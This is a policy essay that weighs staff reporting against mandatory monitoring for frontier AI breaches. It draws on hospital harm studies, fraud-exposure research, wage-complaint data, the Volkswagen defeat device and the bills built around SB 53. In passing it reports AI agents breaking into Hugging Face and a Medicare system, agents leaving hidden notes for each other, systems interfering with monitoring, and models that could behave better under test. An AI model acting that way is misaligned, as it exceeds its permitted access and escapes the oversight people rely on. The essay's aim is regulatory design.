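The gap may be smaller than the study suggests. The institute that developed the trigger tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. They also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, which a nurse may see no reason to report. But a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, also found a large gap, with voluntary reporting at about 4% of what trigger-based review finds.

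*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined why staff don't report harm. Investigators asked hospitals for incident reports on harms to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals had reports for 14% of the harms. Staff hadn't thought another 61% were reportable, according to hospital administrators. The remaining 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but hadn't reported this time.

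These figures give rough estimates for recognition and reporting, two of the four links between a breach and a response. If staff recognised both the 14% of harms they reported and the 25% they would normally have reported but didn't, they recognised 39% of harms and reported 36% of those. The illustrative chain at the start assumed 70% recognition and 30% reporting. The hospitals' reporting rate was close to that assumption, but their recognition rate was much lower.

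HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals' systems had missed 49% of 266 harms, and it was unclear whether they had missed another 16%. The large apparent improvement on 2008 isn't evidence that staff had become more willing to report, because the later study also counted harms that hospitals caught by means other than staff reports. Record reviews and real-time patient monitoring accounted for most of the 94 captured harms.

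Hospitals also had a legal duty to report 15 of those 94 harms to federal or state authorities, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The hospitals had already recorded these events in their own systems, so ignorance of the harm can't explain the missing reports. The sample is small, but the result is a bad sign for SB 53's incident reports, which depend on the same kind of duty.

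The ratio of 354 to four almost certainly won't carry over to AI. Harm in hospitals is common and staff often regard it as a known complication, whereas an engineer who learns that a colleague skipped half the biological-weapons tests has seen something rarer and more obviously wrong. Hospital staff also write charts to treat patients and usually have no reason to falsify them, but a team hiding a skipped test has a reason to falsify its records.

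The point about failing to recognise problems applies better to frontier AI. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden activity by its agents weeks before the Hugging Face hack but didn't realise how serious it was, which is close to what the administrators described.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Fraud is a better model for a breach that somebody is trying to hide. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light, reading roughly 800 news articles on each. They credited whoever started the process that exposed the fraud. For Enron, this was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. By that standard, few of the AI employees in the cases from 2025 and 2026 would get the credit, since they mostly added details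 to stories that were already public.

Sources outside the company's management and board exposed 152 of the cases. Dyck and colleagues attribute 17% of these to employees, more than to any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the SEC 7%. Together, auditors, industry regulators and the SEC, whose jobs involve checking companies, exposed about 30%.

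In October 2002, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and their share of exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Congress had also just given whistleblowing employees new protection, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it had any effect. The standard can't explain the whole rise in auditors' share, because Enron's collapse had also frightened them. Still, the comparison supports giving someone a duty to look for wrongdoing.

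Paying whistleblowers seems to have worked better than protecting them. In health care, where employees could often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act, they exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

None of this shows how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that from an accident of history. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and about a fifth of large listed companies had to find a new auditor. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers all examined these companies with unusual suspicion. Suppose this scrutiny exposed old frauds at 3% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it:

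detection rate ≤ (share of other companies exposed) ÷ (share of Andersen clients exposed)

The result is an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny will have missed some frauds. The best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Depending on what counts as fraud, the estimate ranges from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took formal action. The method relies on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, which earlier studies support.

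Together, the two papers give a rough detection rate for employees. Employees exposed 17% of 152 cases, or about 26, which is 12% of all 216. If only a third of frauds come to light, employees expose about 4% of the total. The real figure may be higher because employees could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, and the two papers define fraud somewhat differently. Even so, it appears that employees can be the largest single source of exposures and still leave nearly all frauds unexposed.

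The same caution applies to a much-quoted figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and internal audits, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of the cases. The sample includes only detected frauds that fraud examiners chose to submit.

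A bigger obstacle to applying this to AI is that the incentives differ. In ACFE's cases, the employer is the victim and usually wants to hear about the fraud. A developer that skips tests to release a model sooner benefits from the breach, at least for a while, and the employee may benefit too through their own stock.

ACFE's figures on speed are more useful. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with seven for those exposed by automated monitoring of transactions. Automated monitoring may catch simpler frauds. But if even part of the five-month difference is due to monitoring, that is a long delay for AI, where a company may have replaced the model by the time anybody reports it. Reporting channels also speed up detection. Frauds lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal channel and 17 at those without one, though organisations that set up hotlines are probably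 better run in other ways.

### Workplace complaints and random inspections

Breaches of wage law often have a victim who knows about them, which should make complaints more likely. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed American shop and restaurant workers and found that 38% had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly management, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues link the low rate of complaints to fear of retaliation. Unionized workers were about eight times as likely to complain to the government.

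The 1.4% is a rate per worker, not per violation. If an employer underpays 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells an agency is 1 − 0.986^20, or about 25%. For the five-person testing team in the earlier example, it would be 7%. Neither number is a safe forecast for engineers, who can more easily afford a lawyer but stand to lose far more money.

Complaints are also a poor guide to where the violations are. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compares industries under the main federal laws on wages and workplace safety. Differences in compliance explained only a small part of the differences in how much workers complained. An agency that follows complaints will therefore send many of its inspectors to the wrong places. In AI, a developer with a trusted hotline could easily generate more reports than a less compliant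 one whose staff are afraid to speak up. But there are so few frontier developers that an authority could avoid this mistake by inspecting all of them.

There is better evidence for random inspections. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected businesses with 409 similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the uninspected businesses. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspections had not reduced sales or damaged credit ratings.

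Because businesses were chosen for inspection at random, the improvement is unlikely to reflect some other difference between them. But the study measured how much harm inspections prevent, not what share of violations they find. Inspectors also had an easier task than they would at an AI company. An inspector can see an unguarded saw from across the room, but judging whether six biological tests can replace 12 takes an expert. Picking companies at random would make little sense in such a small industry, but an official could pick the model, the test and the date at random.

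### Volkswagen's test software

Mandatory checks can fail completely if the company knows what they will be. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test because their software recognised it and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted.

In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagen diesel models on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit that commissioned the work, had not been looking for cheating. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators did further tests and refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

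An AI model that recognised a government test could behave better during it, or a developer could submit a more cautious version than the one its staff use. Anyone can check how a public model behaves outside the test by using it in ordinary ways, but checking a model that only the developer's staff can use requires legal access.

### What inspectors miss

The road tests showed that the cars polluted but not why. Proving intent required documents and the help of people such as James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who pleaded guilty in 2016 and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Similarly, an inspector who finds six test runs when a company promised 12 in its framework can't tell from the count why six are missing. They might have crashed, or a manager might have cancelled them to meet a deadline. A tester who heard the order can tell the inspector which happened. The reason affects the penalty,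 since fines depend on severity under SB 53 and on intent or negligence under EU rules.

Insiders can also expose a false record. If someone invents the six missing results, an inspector who only counts entries will accept the log, much as the regulator in Gujarat accepted invented pollution readings. A colleague who knows that the computers were idle that day can tell the inspector which entries to check.

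Inspectors work from lists based on earlier failures. Before this summer, few lists would have included AI agents leaving each other notes in a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI's staff came across the notes in the course of their work. Dyck and colleagues see this as a general advantage of employees, who learn relevant facts as a by-product of their jobs, while outsiders have to search for them.

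### When a company would report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority can get wrongdoers to confess without making wrongdoing more attractive. Suppose the authority catches a breach with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *s*. A company that stays silent expects to pay *p* × *s*. The authority now offers a reduced fine, *r*, to anyone who confesses first, and sets it just below that amount:

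r < p × s

A company that has committed a breach will confess, because confessing now costs it slightly less than staying silent. The breach still costs the company almost as much as before, so deterrence barely changes. The authority saves the expense of investigating companies that have confessed, and a company that dislikes risk benefits from facing a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

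A reduced fine for self-reporting attracts a company only if it might otherwise be caught and fined more. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and a 30% chance of detection, a company would accept a fine of up to $300,000 for confessing, but with no chance of detection it would accept none. Self-reporting therefore can't replace monitoring or whistleblowers, because it depends on them to create the risk of detection.

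The basic model also leaves out bad publicity. If exposure costs the company *R* in lost business whether it confesses or gets caught, it will confess only if

r + R < p × (s + R)

Under the earlier guess, a company with $500 million in revenue would lose $10 million in business. If the chance of detection were 30%, staying silent would cost it $3.3 million on average, while confessing would cost at least $10 million even if the state waived the fine. Confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%.

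Waiving a larger fine gives a company much more reason to confess. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the same 2% loss of business is €200 million and the maximum EU fine is €300 million, so with the fine waived, confessing is the better choice once the chance of detection passes 40%. Confidentiality would also encourage confession. If the state kept the confession confidential, the first company would do better to confess and pay the full $1 million fine than to stay silent and risk an average loss of $3.3 million. But the public would then learn less, which is a drawback for a law whose main purpose is transparency.

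A company also can't report an incident it hasn't found. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely searches its records will have little to report. If the law required developers to search, they could not excuse a lack of reports by saying they hadn't looked.

### What officials could monitor

The cheapest form of monitoring is a compulsory record of every test that the company promised in its framework, with the model version, the date, the result and the name of whoever approved it. An official could check 12 entries in an afternoon and would almost certainly notice if six were missing. To make later changes detectable, the company could send the authority a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but any change to them would produce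 a different code. The fingerprint can't prevent someone from entering a false result in the first place.

Searching for misbehaviour by AI agents is much harder because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a billion runs and 80 of them involve an incident. A random sample of a million runs would have only an 8% chance of including one. The searchers need triggers, like those the nurses used to review charts. Software that flagged 99% of the incidents and one in 10,000 harmless runs would produce 79 real cases and about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about eight years. A frontier developer can spare the staff for that, but a state office with a handful of experts can't, so the law would probably have to make the company do the search and let officials check part of it.

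OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face hack uncovered the Medicare intrusion, which shows that such searches can work when a company wants to know the answer. AI systems have sometimes interfered with monitoring, so developers would also need to keep the logs out of the systems' reach.

Governments could instead test models before release, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does by agreement with leading developers. Government testing would partly make up for the tests the invented company skipped, since it could reveal a dangerous ability regardless of what the company had recorded in its log. But testing just before release would come too late to address the risks of internal use. Staff at that company were using the model before its release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Government testing also needs continuity, and the centre's director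 left in July after three months, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission can use this power to obtain emails and minutes that no test would reveal. But an official has to decide whom to ask and what to ask for, and a tip will often prompt the request.

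| Form of monitoring | What it would miss | Cost and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test records | False entries, and dangers the framework doesn't mention | Cheap, but details of biological tests could help attackers |
| Searches of agents' logs | Misbehaviour that no trigger describes | Years of staff time, and the logs may contain customers' data |
| Government tests before release | Earlier internal use, and models that behave differently under test | Scarce specialists, possible delays and another place from which thieves could steal a model |
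| Demands for information | Anything officials don't know to ask about | Cheap to send, but companies may resist and the answers contain trade secrets |

### OpenAI's request and the bills in Congress

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes. The Hugging Face hack had not triggered any of California's disclosure rules.

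According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It also wants stronger security throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

This duty would close a gap, since the hack took place during evaluation. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The German wiki probably wouldn't qualify, because anyone could edit it, and neither would a skipped biological test. The company would also do the monitoring itself. OpenAI's tools raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided it needed no action. The duty would achieve little unless the rules specified which alerts the company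 must pass to the state.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July. It would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. This ability would limit the damage once somebody had noticed a problem, but it wouldn't help anyone notice one. For example, OpenAI could presumably have stopped the run on 27 June but saw no need to.

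The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July and still awaiting a hearing in September, relies on published frameworks and audits. Lau and colleagues also describe press reports that the Trump administration was considering a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. It examines its members routinely, without waiting for a complaint, so a regulator that copied it closely would come closer to mandatory monitoring than any of the bills. But industry would have a say in the new regulator's work, which could weaken the examinations.

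### How much the two methods catch together

Suppose reports catch 30% of breaches and monitoring catches 40%. If the two are independent, a breach escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so together they catch 58%. If monitoring would have found every reported breach anyway, the total is 40%, and the reports add nothing except perhaps speed. If they never find the same breach, the total is 70%.

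Hospital studies give some reason to expect different methods to find different cases. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a review of such studies, notes that one method may miss harm that another identifies. At AI companies, the overlap between reporting and monitoring would depend on which breaches insiders choose to report. Suppose half of all breaches are accurately recorded in the logs and somebody conceals the other half. Suppose also that monitoring catches 75% of the recorded breaches and 5% of the concealed ones, or 40% of all breaches. The table compares two groups of insiders, each of which reports 30% of breaches overall.

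| | Recorded breaches caught | Concealed breaches caught | All breaches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| With insiders who report 45% of recorded and 15% of concealed breaches | 86% | 19% | 53% |
| With insiders who report 15% of recorded and 45% of concealed breaches | 79% | 48% | 63% |

All these rates are invented, and the table assumes that the methods are independent within each type of breach. But it suggests that once a company has to keep reliable test records, a report that someone forged them is much more valuable than another report of a missing test. Rewards and legal protection could reflect that difference.

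Monitoring may also change how many people report. Staff who expect an inspector to find the problem have less reason to risk their jobs. If that cut the share of breaches reported from 30% to 10%, the share caught by at least one method, assuming the two work independently, would fall from 58% to 46%. That is still higher than either method achieved alone. Monitoring could equally increase reporting, since routine inspections make it harder to tell that someone has informed. If the share reported rose to 45%, the combined share would reach 67%.
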